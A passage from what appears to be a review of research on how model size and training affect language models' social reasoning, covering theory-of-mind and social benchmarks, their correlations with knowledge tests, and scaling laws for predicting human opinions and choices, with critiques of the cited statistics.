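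- If neither knows the other's profession, they should choose "bicycle", since it doesn't depend on either one.

Every player also learns what the other player knows. Each of the 10 pairs of professions played under all three conditions with three prompts: one for an immediate answer, one for step-by-step reasoning, and one specifically for reasoning about the other player's knowledge. This made 90 games for each of 14 models, including four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1B to 27B, and four Gemma 4 models.

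Even when both players knew everything, most models failed to agree on the expected word in more than half of their games. When only one player knew the other's profession, success rates were mostly around 20% to 30%. These games usually failed because the better-informed player ignored what the other didn't know and chose a word related to its own profession or to both professions. When neither player knew anything, most models failed almost every game unless the prompt told them to think about the other player, and even then they succeeded in only 10% to 30% of games.

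Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is not open-weight, succeeded almost every time in the first two conditions. Among the open-weight models, only Gemma 4 31B consistently gave reasoning that fitted what the players knew and then made the expected choice. The smaller Gemma 4 models did not, which suggests that size helps. Gemma 3 27B also fell short despite being almost as large as Gemma 4 31B, so the newer training must matter too. Gemma 4 26B did not succeed consistently either, though it uses only about 4 billion of its parameters at a time.

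Ten games per combination of condition and prompt are too few to show how scores change across the four sizes of Gemma 3. One game changes a score by 10 percentage points, and at a success rate of 50% the margin of error is about 31 points. Combining the three prompts reduces the margin to 18 points, which is still as large as many of the differences of interest.

The right answer in the third condition is also debatable. Nobody told the players how the researchers chose the words, so a surgeon who knew nothing about the other player could reasonably hope that "stitches" would stand out. Rocca and colleagues have not yet tried the game on people, and Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled in this condition without the extra prompting. Gemini also generated the scenarios, so the word associations it had to guess were its own, which may partly explain its near-perfect results in the other conditions.

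Step-by-step prompts mostly reduced matches on the wrong word, which often came from luck or a shared habit. Only the most capable models used the extra reasoning to match on the correct word more often. Some models correctly worked out what both players knew but still chose a word that lost the game.

### A wider range of social tasks

Nested beliefs and word games cover only a narrow part of social reasoning. Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *CogToM*, tried to cover much more, with 8,513 four-option questions in Chinese and English on 46 kinds of task. The topics include mixed feelings, white lies, sarcasm, social blunders and differences in taste. The researchers asked each question five times with the options in different orders, so a model's preference for a particular letter would have little effect.

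Their 22 models include two pairs that differ in size but belong to the same generation. Llama 2 13B beat Llama 2 7B, and Qwen2.5 72B beat Qwen2.5 7B. The Llama 2 models all scored between about 45% and 55%, so the gain from 7B to 13B was at most about 10 points. Meta's base versions of those two sizes differ by 9.5 points on MMLU, which tests knowledge, and 14.1 on GSM8K, which tests mathematics. Llama 2's social gain could therefore have matched its knowledge gain in points, but it was almost certainly smaller than its mathematics gain.

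Improved training had a larger effect than this size difference. Qwen2.5 7B scored higher than Llama 2 13B, and higher than Mixtral 8x7B, an older model with several times as many parameters.

Some kinds of social question leave little room for larger models to improve. Most models scored between 80% and 95% on emotion, desire and non-literal speech. On task types that earlier language-model tests had covered, average scores were mostly between 90% and 100%. Two sizes of a recent model could therefore look equally good on these tasks, as they do on GSM8K, because both score near the maximum.

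At the other extreme, the typical score was only about 20% on questions about what somebody else can see, which is lower than guessing would achieve. Tong and colleagues suggest that skills like this, which come easily to people, remain hard for models however large they grow, but their test is weak evidence for that. One of the two tasks in this category has 300 questions, all made by swapping new nouns into five sets of examples, so a model that misunderstood those few layouts would fail hundreds of questions. The prompt also told models to answer without any reasoning, which is a serious handicap when the task is to picture a scene from another position.

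A similar problem affects the comparison between developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote most of the questions and their first answers, and the researchers reconsidered any question on which human annotators disagreed with it. This probably raised GPT-5.1's score a little. It should matter less when comparing two sizes of Llama or Qwen, since neither was used to write the test.

### From understanding people to answering them

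A model can understand a quarrel without being able to help a user write a good reply. *SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) tests these two skills separately, using real conversations from a Chinese social networking app. Each conversation ends at an awkward moment, such as a rejection, a sarcastic remark or a question meant to test the other person's commitment. Eight models analysed the last message and wrote a reply, and three annotators trained in psychology or linguistics scored the results for 312 conversations from 0 to 10.

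Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.0 for identifying the motive behind the message, compared with 5.7 for a human expert. When replying directly, Gemini scored 5.9 and the expert 6.4. Every other model scored at least 0.9 points below the expert on direct replies. Only one person supplied the human answers, so the results don't establish how well people do in general, but Gemini's own scores still show a gap between analysis and reply.

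Writing out an analysis first didn't close this gap. For all eight models, annotators preferred the direct reply to the one written after a structured analysis, which they chose in 31% to 49% of comparisons. In one case, a model's analysis included a plan to change the subject, and the reply did so abruptly, while the direct reply moved the conversation on more naturally.

The harm was less consistent than Huang and colleagues suggest, because three models had a higher average score after the analysis, including GPT-4o, which scored 5.1 after it and 4.5 without it. The human expert's replies also got slightly worse after the analysis, so the rigid format may explain part of the drop. Still, long reasoning helps a great deal on Hi-ToM, where the task is to work out who believes what, but much less when the task is to say something tactful.

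These results don't show how model size affects social reasoning, because the study includes no pair of open-weight models that differ only in size. The nearest pairs are Claude 4 Opus and Sonnet, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, but their developers don't publish the models' sizes.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected human judgements on a larger scale in *Social Arena*. They had 15 models play characters in 5,702 scenes. In one, two former colleagues meet for coffee after one has raised money for a successful company and the other faces a reorganisation at work. Each model wrote what its character thought was going on, then the character's next line. At least three annotators compared each pair of answers, and the researchers turned the results into an Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players by whom they beat.

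Three closed models led the ranking, larger open-weight models filled the middle, and Qwen3 32B, gpt-oss-20b and OLMo 3.1 32B Think came last. This order is consistent with size helping, but the models also differ in developer and training. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max finished near the top and its Qwen3 32B near the bottom, but they may differ in more than size, since Qwen3-Max is closed and the tested version dates from January 2026.

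Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that social intelligence is "largely orthogonal to problem-solving abilities". They cite pairs such as Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3-Max, which do about equally well on science and coding tests but differ greatly here. A few such pairs show that models with similar problem-solving ability can differ in social intelligence, but they don't show that the two abilities are unrelated. The low ranking of the three smaller models suggests that they are related, since small models usually do worse at problem-solving too.

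The annotators' written comments are consistent with the finding from real conversations. Six of the ten most common themes were about what the character did, such as whether it calmed a conflict or made progress on a problem, and on most of the common themes annotators criticised more than they praised. They commented less on how well the character understood the other character.

Communication was also the weakest area in *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). For each of 137 Chinese-language items, a model ranks three possible responses from best to worst. Only a completely correct order counts, so guessing would succeed one time in six. Five leading models averaged 75% overall, compared with 70% for 14 people, but on communication the models averaged 43% and the people 52%. In one item about a first meeting, most people ranked an absurdly deep bow as the worst response, while two of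 the models always ranked it second.

Qi and colleagues suggest that current scaling may not reliably improve communication, because the two models with the best overall scores had the lowest communication scores. Their experiment can't support this, because the five models come from five developers, so no comparison isolates the effect of size, and the communication score depends on just 12 items. In calculating the margins of error, the researchers also treated the 15 runs, three per model, as 15 separate models. This makes the results look more certain than they are, and the gap between people and models on communication was only just significant as reported.

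To compare model sizes properly, researchers would need to give several models from one family the same conversations and ask people to judge the replies. Using a language model as the judge would be much cheaper, but Wang and colleagues found that this doesn't yet work well. On 152 comparisons with four possible verdicts, a human annotator matched the expert verdict 84% of the time, while GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max each matched it between 43% and 45% of the time. Judges that unreliable could easily miss a real difference between a small model and a large one, or rate the larger model higher for qualities that people don't care about.

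## Whether social scores rise and fall with general ability

Because tests on several sizes of one model are rare, researchers more often compare many different models to see whether those that do well on MMLU, the knowledge test, also do well on a social test. These models range from weak to strong, so if social reasoning improves with size as knowledge does, the two scores should rise and fall together.

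Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, is the usual measure of how closely models' scores on two tests rise and fall together. It is 1 when the scores lie on a rising straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when they lie on a falling straight line.

Two abilities can be highly correlated and still improve at different rates, because correlation doesn't measure how steep the line is. In Meta's scores for the three sizes of Llama 3, Social IQa and MMLU correlate at 0.999, but Social IQa rises only about 0.22 points for each MMLU point.

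A low correlation is ambiguous too. It may mean that social reasoning depends on something other than general ability, but it may also occur because the test is unreliable or the models are too similar for a pattern to show.

### Two early studies that disagreed

*EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023) found a correlation of 0.97 between MMLU and a new test of emotional understanding. *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reported a relatively low correlation between academic tests and its new social test, SESI. The paper's scores imply a correlation of about 0.5 between SESI and MMLU. The strongest model in either study was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so both results describe old models.

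EQ-Bench has 60 questions, each about a tense dialogue that GPT-4 wrote. In one, Cecilia tells Brandon, a critic, that his words can shatter lives, and he answers that people who can't take criticism are in the wrong industry. The model rates from 0 to 10 how offended, empathetic, confident and dismissive Brandon would feel. The scoring program scales the four ratings to add up to 10 and compares them with Paech's. For example, ratings of 6, 0, 7 and 7 become 3, 0, 3.5 and 3.5. Paech's answer is 1, 0, 4 and 5, so the differences add up to 4 and the model scores 10 − 4 = 6 out of 10. Random ratings would average about 0.

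SESI has about 500 four-option questions based on popular posts in a Reddit forum for relationship advice. One question is about how a poster should deal with a roommate's boyfriend who has stayed for over a month, behaved rudely and gone through the poster's belongings. The right answer is to check the lease, involve the landlord if necessary and consider a lock for the bedroom door. One wrong answer mainly describes how the poster feels, which would suit a different question. GPT-3.5 wrote the right answers by summarising the five most popular replies to each post.

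Xu and colleagues tested 13 models and concluded that social intelligence is distinct from academic intelligence, because SESI correlated less with the academic tests than those tests did with one another. Their scores don't support such a sharp division, because MMLU's correlation with Natural Questions, another test of factual knowledge, was only 0.51, about the same as its correlation with SESI.

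The original GPT-3, called davinci, also lowers the correlation. It scored 0.4% on SESI, where guessing would give 25%. As a base model, it probably failed to answer in a usable form. Without it, the correlation between SESI and MMLU is about 0.6. The way Xu and colleagues made the questions may have lowered the correlation further. GPT-3.5 wrote the right answers and some of the wrong ones, and it scored highest on SESI with 55.2%, just ahead of GPT-4, even though GPT-4 scored 14 points higher on MMLU.

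If social intelligence were a separate ability, scores on two tests of it should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with scores on a knowledge test. Across the ten models in both studies, EQ-Bench and SESI correlate at about 0.74. EQ-Bench's correlation with MMLU is much higher, at 0.97, although the two figures come from different sets of models.

The 0.97 correlation has its own weakness, because Paech considered agreement with standard tests a desirable feature of a benchmark and took the high correlation as evidence that EQ-Bench worked. SECEU, an earlier test with similar questions, would have failed that check, since it correlates with MMLU at less than 0.3 across the eight models with both scores in Paech's appendix. Paech's criticisms of SECEU are reasonable, since the test placed two of OpenAI's weakest models at or above the human average. But if researchers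 keep only the social tests that agree with MMLU, those tests will make social and general ability look more alike than they are.

Both studies included the chat versions of Llama 2, so different sizes can be compared directly. The MMLU scores are the ones Paech lists, and the last column is corrected for guessing.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | Gain from 7B to 70B, corrected for guessing |
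|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQ-Bench | 25.4 | 32.3 | 51.6 | 26 |
| SESI | 41.6 | 39.2 | 49.4 | 10 |
| MMLU | 45.8 | 53.6 | 63.0 | 23 |

On EQ-Bench, the social gain is slightly larger than the knowledge gain, even though Paech ran the 70B model in a more heavily compressed form than the other two. On SESI, the social gain is less than half the knowledge gain. SESI has about 500 questions, which puts the margin of error on its gain at 8 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the shortfall. The same three models can therefore seem to gain as much in social reasoning as in knowledge, or much less, depending on the test.

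### Eight newer open-weight models

*Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) compares several social tests on the same eight newer instruct models: OLMo 2 at 7B and 13B, Qwen2.5 at 7B, 32B and 72B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Falcon3 10B. All eight scored above 70% on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

With so few models, the researchers preferred Kendall's τ to Pearson's r. Kendall's τ uses only the order of the scores. For every pair of models, it asks whether the one that scores higher on the first test also scores higher on the second. If P pairs have the same order on both tests and Q pairs have opposite orders, then without ties:

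τ = (P − Q)/(P + Q)

Eight models make 28 pairs. A τ of 0.93 means that 27 pairs have the same order on both tests, and a τ of 0.36 means that 19 do.

The table gives τ between each test and two academic benchmarks, MMLU and BBH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). It includes logical reasoning for comparison.

| Test | τ with MMLU | τ with BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 0.93 | 0.86 |
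| Pragmatics | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| EQ-Bench | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Theory of mind (SimpleToM) | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Predicting and judging behaviour (SimpleToM) | −0.07 | −0.14 |
| Social IQa | −0.21 | −0.29 |

The pragmatics test has questions about what people mean when they use irony, metaphors, indirect requests and similar language. SimpleToM has questions about short stories, such as one about Mary and a can of mouldy crisps. The theory-of-mind question is whether she is likely to know about the mould. The others are whether she will pay for the crisps and whether paying was reasonable.

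Scores for understanding what people mean therefore rise and fall closely with scores for knowledge and logic. The other social results are much less certain. With eight models, τ must reach about 0.64 to differ significantly from zero, and reversing the order of a single pair of models changes it by 0.07. The data can't rule out a fairly strong link between MMLU and either EQ-Bench or theory of mind.

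The negative figure for Social IQa is especially weak evidence. Momentè and colleagues scored the test by the probability models assigned to each answer, apparently in completion format, where large differences in model size barely change the score. When scores are this close, small quirks of training and errors in the answer key can easily determine the ranking.

The researchers also had the models play dialogue games. In three of these, Private/Shared, the Reference Game and the Image Game, the larger Llama 3.3 70B beat Llama 3.1 8B by a larger ratio than it did on MMLU. In Private/Shared, which resembles a theory-of-mind test, a model plays a customer filling in a form with a service agent, and after each turn it must say what the agent already knows. In the Reference Game, one player describes one of three grids so that the other can pick it out.

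But ratios exaggerate such differences, because a small model can score close to zero in a game, while guessing alone gives 25% on MMLU. The game scores reflect both how many games a model managed to play and how well it played them, and their correlations with the instruction-following benchmark IFEval ranged from 0.62 to 0.76. Some of the larger model's advantage may therefore come from following the rules more reliably. The two Llama models also come from different releases, so they differ in training as well as size.

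Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B are similar in size and do about equally well on MMLU and BBH, but their scores differ widely in the Image Game, Private/Shared and two versions of Wordle. Size alone therefore did not guarantee a high score. The eight models ranked in almost the same order on EQ-Bench and Private/Shared (τ = 0.98). Both tests may depend on a skill that MMLU doesn't measure, but with eight models and dozens of correlations, a few very high values could occur by chance.

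### Why EQ-Bench gives both 0.97 and 0.36

EQ-Bench and MMLU scores have a correlation of r = 0.97 in Paech's data but only τ = 0.36 in the later study. Part of the gap comes from the different coefficients, since τ is usually lower than r for the same data. For the 16 models with both scores in Paech's appendix, r is 0.97 and τ is 0.86.

The selection of models matters more. Paech's 16 range from Oasst-Pythia 12B, which scores 27% on MMLU and 7.7 on EQ-Bench, to GPT-4, which scores 86.4% and 62.9. Momentè and colleagues excluded the weakest models when they required 70% on IFEval. Cutting off part of the range weakens a correlation even if the underlying relationship stays the same, an effect that statisticians call range restriction. It shows up clearly in the seven of Paech's models that score between 60% and 75% on MMLU:

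| Model | MMLU | EQ-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 61.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 | 51.6 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 64.3 | 37.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 67.7 | 43.8 |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 70.0 | 49.2 |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 70.0 | 49.5 |
| Synthia 70B | 70.1 | 50.0 |

For these seven models, r is 0.56 and τ is 0.39, close to the 0.36 in the later study. The tests and scores are the same as before, but the MMLU scores span 9 points instead of 59, so a single unusual model affects the correlation much more. Llama 2 70B has the second-lowest MMLU score of the seven and the highest EQ-Bench score. Without it, r would be 0.93.

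A standard formula predicts the size of the effect. If the relationship is linear and the scatter around the line is the same everywhere, the correlation in the narrower group is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the standard deviation of MMLU scores in the narrower group divided by that in the full group. Here the standard deviation falls from 14.8 points to 3.7, so u is 0.25 and the formula turns 0.97 into 0.71. The actual figure of 0.56 is lower still, which is unsurprising with only seven models.

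A τ of 0.36 among capable models is therefore compatible with a very strong relationship across the full range from weak to strong models. Range restriction may not explain the whole drop in the later study, though, because its models are also newer and were trained differently.

### One factor behind most academic scores

Models that score well on one academic test tend to score well on others, so a single number captures most of the difference between models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared 77 base models from 21 families on eight tests covering areas such as knowledge, mathematics, programming and common sense. The first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that varied most from model to model, explained nearly 80% of the variation.

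The component rises with training compute in an almost straight line within each family:

S = θ log C + ν

S is the model's value on the component, and C is its training compute. The slope θ and the starting level ν differ between families, because some developers get more ability out of the same compute.

Even tests that share this component improve at different rates. The component's weight is 0.55 for GSM8K, the mathematics test, 0.45 for MMLU and 0.24 for WinoGrande, the test of ambiguous words. As a model's score on the component increases, its GSM8K score therefore rises more than twice as fast as its WinoGrande score. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the weight is only 0.08.

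*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) applied a method from research on human intelligence to 591 models and 12 tests. The average correlation between two tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% in people. Models' scores on this factor correlated with their number of parameters at 0.54, and the gains were steepest up to about 10 billion parameters. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten standard benchmarks.

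Neither Ruan and colleagues nor Ilić and Gignac included a test of social reasoning, so their results can't show whether it belongs to the same factor. Researchers also disagree about what the factor is. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it is largely a stand-in for model size. If knowledge and social reasoning each correlated with size at 0.8 and had nothing else in common, they would still correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because larger models would be better at both.

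This shared growth is what we would look for to see whether scaling improves both social reasoning and general ability, although an analysis of whether they are a single ability has to remove it. But the correlation alone doesn't show how much of the growth comes from size and how much from better training, which also tends to raise many scores at once.

### Newer studies with several social tests

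The largest recent comparison of social tests supports a link between model size and social scores. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 pragmatics datasets. Models' average scores on the two kinds of dataset correlated at 0.68. Models above 8B and up to 32B did better than smaller ones, with estimated odds of a correct answer about 1.3 times as high. Models above 32B did better still, with odds about 1.2 times those of the middle group. A model that would score 50% in the smallest group would therefore score about 56% in the middle group and 61% in the largest.

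A model's theory-of-mind score also predicted its pragmatics score better than its general language ability did. Tsvilodub and colleagues measured that ability with tests of grammar and of whether one sentence follows from another. They didn't include MMLU or a mathematics test in this comparison, so general knowledge and reasoning could still explain why the two social scores are related.

The link between social scores and general ability weakens in games between models. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) ran a tournament of 22 games for ten models, seven of them open-weight with 1.7B to 32B parameters. It rated the players with Elo scores and compared the rankings using Spearman's coefficient, which is Pearson's r calculated on ranks. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and ToMBench and FANToM are theory-of-mind tests.

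| Type of game | MMLU-Pro | ToMBench | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden roles, such as Werewolf | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Simple strategic choices, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Sharing and trading resources | −0.05 | −0.09 | 0.41 |

Models with higher knowledge scores did better at games in which players must work out who is secretly on the other side. In games about sharing and trading, knowledge scores had no visible correlation with performance, although with ten models only correlation coefficients above about 0.65 are clearly different from zero. Larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones. In bluffing games, for example, Gemma 3 4B came third and Gemma 3 27B came last.

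He and colleagues suggest that current training improves general reasoning and theory of mind more than strategic play. But some losses may reflect a model's habits more than its understanding. In a bargaining game, GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half of the tokens at stake. A model that has learned to be accommodating could accept such offers even if it understood its opponent perfectly.

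Secret keeping followed theory of mind more closely than knowledge. The rates at which models avoided giving away a secret word or place in two of the hidden-role games correlated with FANToM at 0.85 and 0.91, but with MMLU-Pro and GPQA, a test of advanced science, at only 0.34 to 0.51. Skill at predicting how people will answer questions, however, follows knowledge very closely. Scores on *SimBench* (2025) and MMLU-Pro correlated at 0.94 across eight models.

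A model can be good at recognising feelings but poor at responding to them. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented across perception, cognition, and interaction*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine leading models in Chinese and English on questions with right answers, such as naming a speaker's emotion, and on open-ended emotional conversations. GPT-5 had the second-highest score on the questions in both languages, but in the conversations it ranked last in Chinese and second to last in English. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two scores was −0.25 in Chinese and −0.08 in English.

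Lv and colleagues conclude that emotional skills don't grow uniformly with general ability or model size. The study can't establish this for size, because no two models differ only in parameter count. Range restriction is also a problem here, since a comparison of nine leading models could miss a pattern that would be obvious if weaker ones were included.

*PerSo* (2026) compares model sizes using scenes in which one person tries to persuade another. It scores cognitive skill (understanding the situation) separately from behavioural skill (acting well in it). From the 4B to the 27B Gemma model, the behavioural score rises by 10.5 points and the cognitive scores by an average of about 8.4. Models that are better at one skill are usually better at the other, but the relative size of the gains varies between model families.

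## Scaling laws for predicting human opinions and behaviour

Researchers can separate the effect of scale from that of better training by training a set of models with the same architecture and source of training text. They vary only the compute and measure how the error on each task changes. But these models are usually small, because dozens of training runs are expensive.

*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) uses 85 such models to study how well language models predict people's answers and choices. All 85 use the Qwen3 architecture and were trained on the same collection of web text. They have 0.2 billion to 12 billion parameters, and training each took 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations.

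A fixed compute budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. At six operations per parameter per token, 10²⁰ operations can train a 1B model on about 17 billion tokens or a 2B model on about 8 billion. The suite includes several combinations at each budget, and the researchers used the best one to draw the trend. Parameters and text therefore both grow along the trend line, so it shows the effect of compute, not of parameters alone.

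### The law and the three tasks

Ziems and colleagues describe the trend with a standard scaling law:

log L = β log C + α

L is the loss, a measure of error that falls as a model assigns more probability to the answers people gave. C is the training compute. The slope β measures how fast the loss changes as compute grows, so it is negative when scaling helps. The intercept α sets the overall level of error, so a harder task has a higher α.

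With base-10 logarithms, the same law can be written L = 10^α × C^β. If β is −0.25, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.25, or about 0.56.

The researchers fitted the law to three tasks:

- In the World Values Survey task, the model predicts how a group of people divided their answers. A group might be rural, working-class women of a certain age and education in Bangladesh, and the question might be how important family is in their lives.
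- In the psychology task, the model reads a record of somebody's choices in an experiment and predicts the next one. Many of the experiments resemble a row of slot machines, where the person tries to find out which one pays best.
- In the panel task, the model sees a person's answers to a US survey that has followed the same people since 1986, and predicts an answer from 2019.

Loss fell steadily with compute on all three. The fits had an r² of 0.85 for the values survey, 0.97 for the experiments and 0.88 for the panel, where 1 would mean that every point lay on the line. This is strong evidence that small models get better at predicting people when they get more compute and nothing else changes. But the lines cover only a hundredfold range of compute, and they use only the best model at each budget, so they rest on fewer than 85 points. The researchers also didn't test these models on mathematics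 or knowledge, so we can't tell from the slopes whether social prediction improves more slowly than those skills.

### Would 83 times more compute bring the error near zero?

The 85 models are too weak to show how well a useful model would do, so Ziems and colleagues also tested 35 open-weight base models with up to 70 billion parameters. They used these to work out how loss translates into accuracy. This two-stage method, which predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

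The values survey needs only the first stage because its loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can be interpreted directly. The divergence is Σ P log(P/Q), where P is the share of people who gave each answer and Q is the share the model predicted. It is zero when the two match. Suppose 90% of a group say yes and 10% say no. With natural logarithms, a model that predicts 60% and 40% has a divergence of about 0.23, and one that predicts 44% and 56% has about 0.47.

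The best open model for India had an average divergence of 0.23, and the best for Myanmar had 0.48. In the purpose-trained models, divergence for Myanmar fell by 0.25 with each tenfold increase in compute. From this slope, Ziems and colleagues estimated that Myanmar's divergence would approach zero with as little as 83 times more compute (10^(0.48/0.25) ≈ 83).

That calculation doesn't follow from their law. Dividing 0.48 by 0.25 assumes that each tenfold increase in compute subtracts 0.25 from the loss. Under the stated law, a slope of −0.25 multiplies the loss by 0.56 instead, and 83 times the compute brings it to

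0.48 × 83^−0.25 ≈ 0.16

In the yes-or-no example, this is like moving from a prediction of 44% to one of 66% when the true figure is 90%, which would be a large improvement but still a poor forecast. Cutting the divergence to a tenth of its current level would take 10,000 times the compute, and no finite amount of compute would bring it to zero.

The slope may instead be the amount subtracted from the loss with each tenfold increase, in which case the calculation is right but the law is different. A straight line can't hold for long either, since it would soon predict a divergence below zero, which is impossible. Sampling noise in the survey also limits how low the measured divergence can go. Some groups may have as few as 30 respondents, and with four possible answers, random variation among 30 people produces an average divergence of about 0.05 even for a model that predicts the true proportions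 exactly.

Applying the slope to much larger models is also risky. Llama 2 7B, one of the 35 open models, took about 8 × 10²² operations to train by the usual estimate, more than 800 times the largest compute budget used to fit the slope. Scaling laws sometimes hold far beyond the models used to fit them. Ziems and colleagues cite Held's forecast of a 25B model's loss, which was accurate to within 0.2% and was based on models trained with about 300 times less compute. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes a suite designed to test such extrapolation, with 81 smaller models for fitting the law and seven larger ones for checking its predictions. The survey forecast has had no comparable test.

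### The slower panel task

The forecast for the panel is much worse. The best open model, Yi 1.5 34B, predicted 65% of the answers correctly with a loss of 0.9. Ziems and colleagues estimate that gaining another 5 percentage points would require the loss to fall by 0.36, which would take more than 1,000 times the compute. Yi 1.5 34B used about 7 × 10²³ operations, so a model that accurate would need about 7 × 10²⁶, nearly 20 times the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta budgeted for its largest Llama 3 model.

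This estimate also depends on how one reads the slope. If the researchers did the same division as for Myanmar, a factor of 1,000 implies a slope of about −0.12. Under the stated law, that slope would take the loss from 0.9 to 0.54 with only about 70 times the compute. Loss would still fall more slowly on the panel than on Myanmar, where the same proportional cut would take about 8 times the compute.

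The researchers also estimate that scaling could raise accuracy on the panel to at most 77%, by extending their straight-line fit between loss and accuracy to a loss of zero. But a model with zero loss would give every correct answer a probability of 1, so its accuracy would be 100%. The relationship therefore can't stay linear down to zero loss, and 77% isn't a real ceiling. The real ceiling depends on how predictable people's lives are, which nobody knows.

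The same uncertainty affects the most optimistic forecast for the experiments. In an experiment on when people try new options or stick with old ones, the best model correctly predicted 72% of choices. Ziems and colleagues estimate that 40 times more compute would raise this to 90%, but only if people choose consistently enough for that accuracy to be possible.

### Prediction and general ability

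Ziems and colleagues next asked whether open models that do well on general benchmarks also predict people well, using Ruan and colleagues' approach. They summarised 14 benchmarks in one general factor, which explained 62% of the variation in scores between models. This factor accounted for 60% of the variation in how well models predicted survey answers for Canada, but 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan.

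The researchers attribute the difference to training text. In a sample of a billion tokens from the collection used to train the 85 models, they counted 27,107 mentions of large Canadian cities and 761 of large cities in Myanmar. Across eight countries, the logarithm of these counts correlated at 0.7 with the strength of the link to general ability, which is only just significant for so small a sample. Pakistan fits the explanation badly, because its cities had almost five times as many mentions as Myanmar's (3,627), yet its link was the weakest of the eight.

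A weak link with general ability doesn't mean that scaling has no effect. The purpose-trained models improved at predicting answers from Myanmar almost exactly as the law describes. Several of the psychology experiments show a similar mismatch between the two methods:

| What the models predicted | r² with compute, purpose-trained models | r² with general ability, open models |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers in Myanmar | 0.90 | 0.08 |
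| How people with and without amnesia learn categories | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Choices between options with linked rewards | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| When people try new options | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Purchases based on reviews of varying reliability | 0.57 | 0.72 |

One possible reason is that the purpose-trained models all read the same text, so more compute lets them learn more from what it contains about Myanmar. Open models have different training data, and a developer who adds textbooks and code will raise a model's benchmark scores without teaching it anything about Myanmar. The compute ranges also differ, and a task that is too hard for every model trained with 10²⁰ operations can still produce different scores among larger models. That may be why the results of the experiment with linked rewards are flat in one column but not in the other.

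The reported r² between the panel and general ability is 0.60, but this figure is doubtful. The panel's strongest correlation with any single benchmark is only 0.43 in absolute value. If every model had a score on every test, a general-ability factor that explains 62% of the variation in those benchmarks could correlate with the panel at no more than about 0.55, an r² of 0.30.

The Canadian results correlated most closely with WinoGrande and HellaSwag, two tests of common sense, at 0.78 and 0.73 in absolute value. The correlation with programming was 0.38. In the experiment about trying new options, the results correlated most closely with MMLU, at 0.80. Skill at predicting people therefore seems to grow more alongside knowledge and common sense than formal problem-solving, although the paper gives no separate figure for GSM8K.

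### Tasks that stayed flat after fine-tuning

In at least a third of the experiments, performance seemed unlikely to improve much with scale. In one, loss didn't fall with compute, and in seven others, lower loss was only weakly related to higher accuracy. The models might have been too small to pick up the pattern from the prompt, so Ziems and colleagues trained some models directly on records of people's choices. They used four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5B to 7B, and three of Llama 3, from 1B to 8B.

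They then tested the five least promising experiments. The largest model did significantly better than the smallest on only one of them, which concerned how people's patience for delayed rewards relates to their willingness to explore. The other four stayed flat:

- choosing between options with linked rewards;
- learning one task after another without forgetting the first;
- learning tasks that look alike but may need different strategies;
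- choosing between risky gambles.

Two comparison experiments that had scaled well before did improve with size after the same training, so the training itself evidently worked.

Ziems and colleagues conclude that scale alone is not enough where people's habits of thought differ from the models'. But the flat results could also arise because people often choose differently when they face the same gamble twice, which limits how well any model can predict their choices. If a 0.5B model is already close to that limit, a larger one can't do much better. The paper doesn't rule this out. Measuring how consistently people repeat their own choices would help to separate the two explanations.

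### Forty-five models on twenty datasets

*SimBench* covers a wider range of predictions, with 45 models and 20 datasets that include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. The models predict how a whole group will divide its answers. The score is roughly

S = 100 × (1 − model's error / error of an even split)

If 80% of people would divert a runaway train and 20% would do nothing, predicting an even split is wrong by 30 points. A model that predicts 70% and 30% is wrong by 10 points and scores about 67. A negative score means the model did worse than an even split.

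| Family and sizes | Base models | Instruct models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1: 8B, 70B, 405B | 4.1, 1.2, – | −0.2, 16.6, 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5: 7B, 32B, 72B | 8.8, 12.3, 13.3 | 6.4, 23.8, 27.6 |
| Gemma 3: 4B, 12B, 27B | −0.7, 7.7, 5.5 | −1.9, 18.6, 18.3 |
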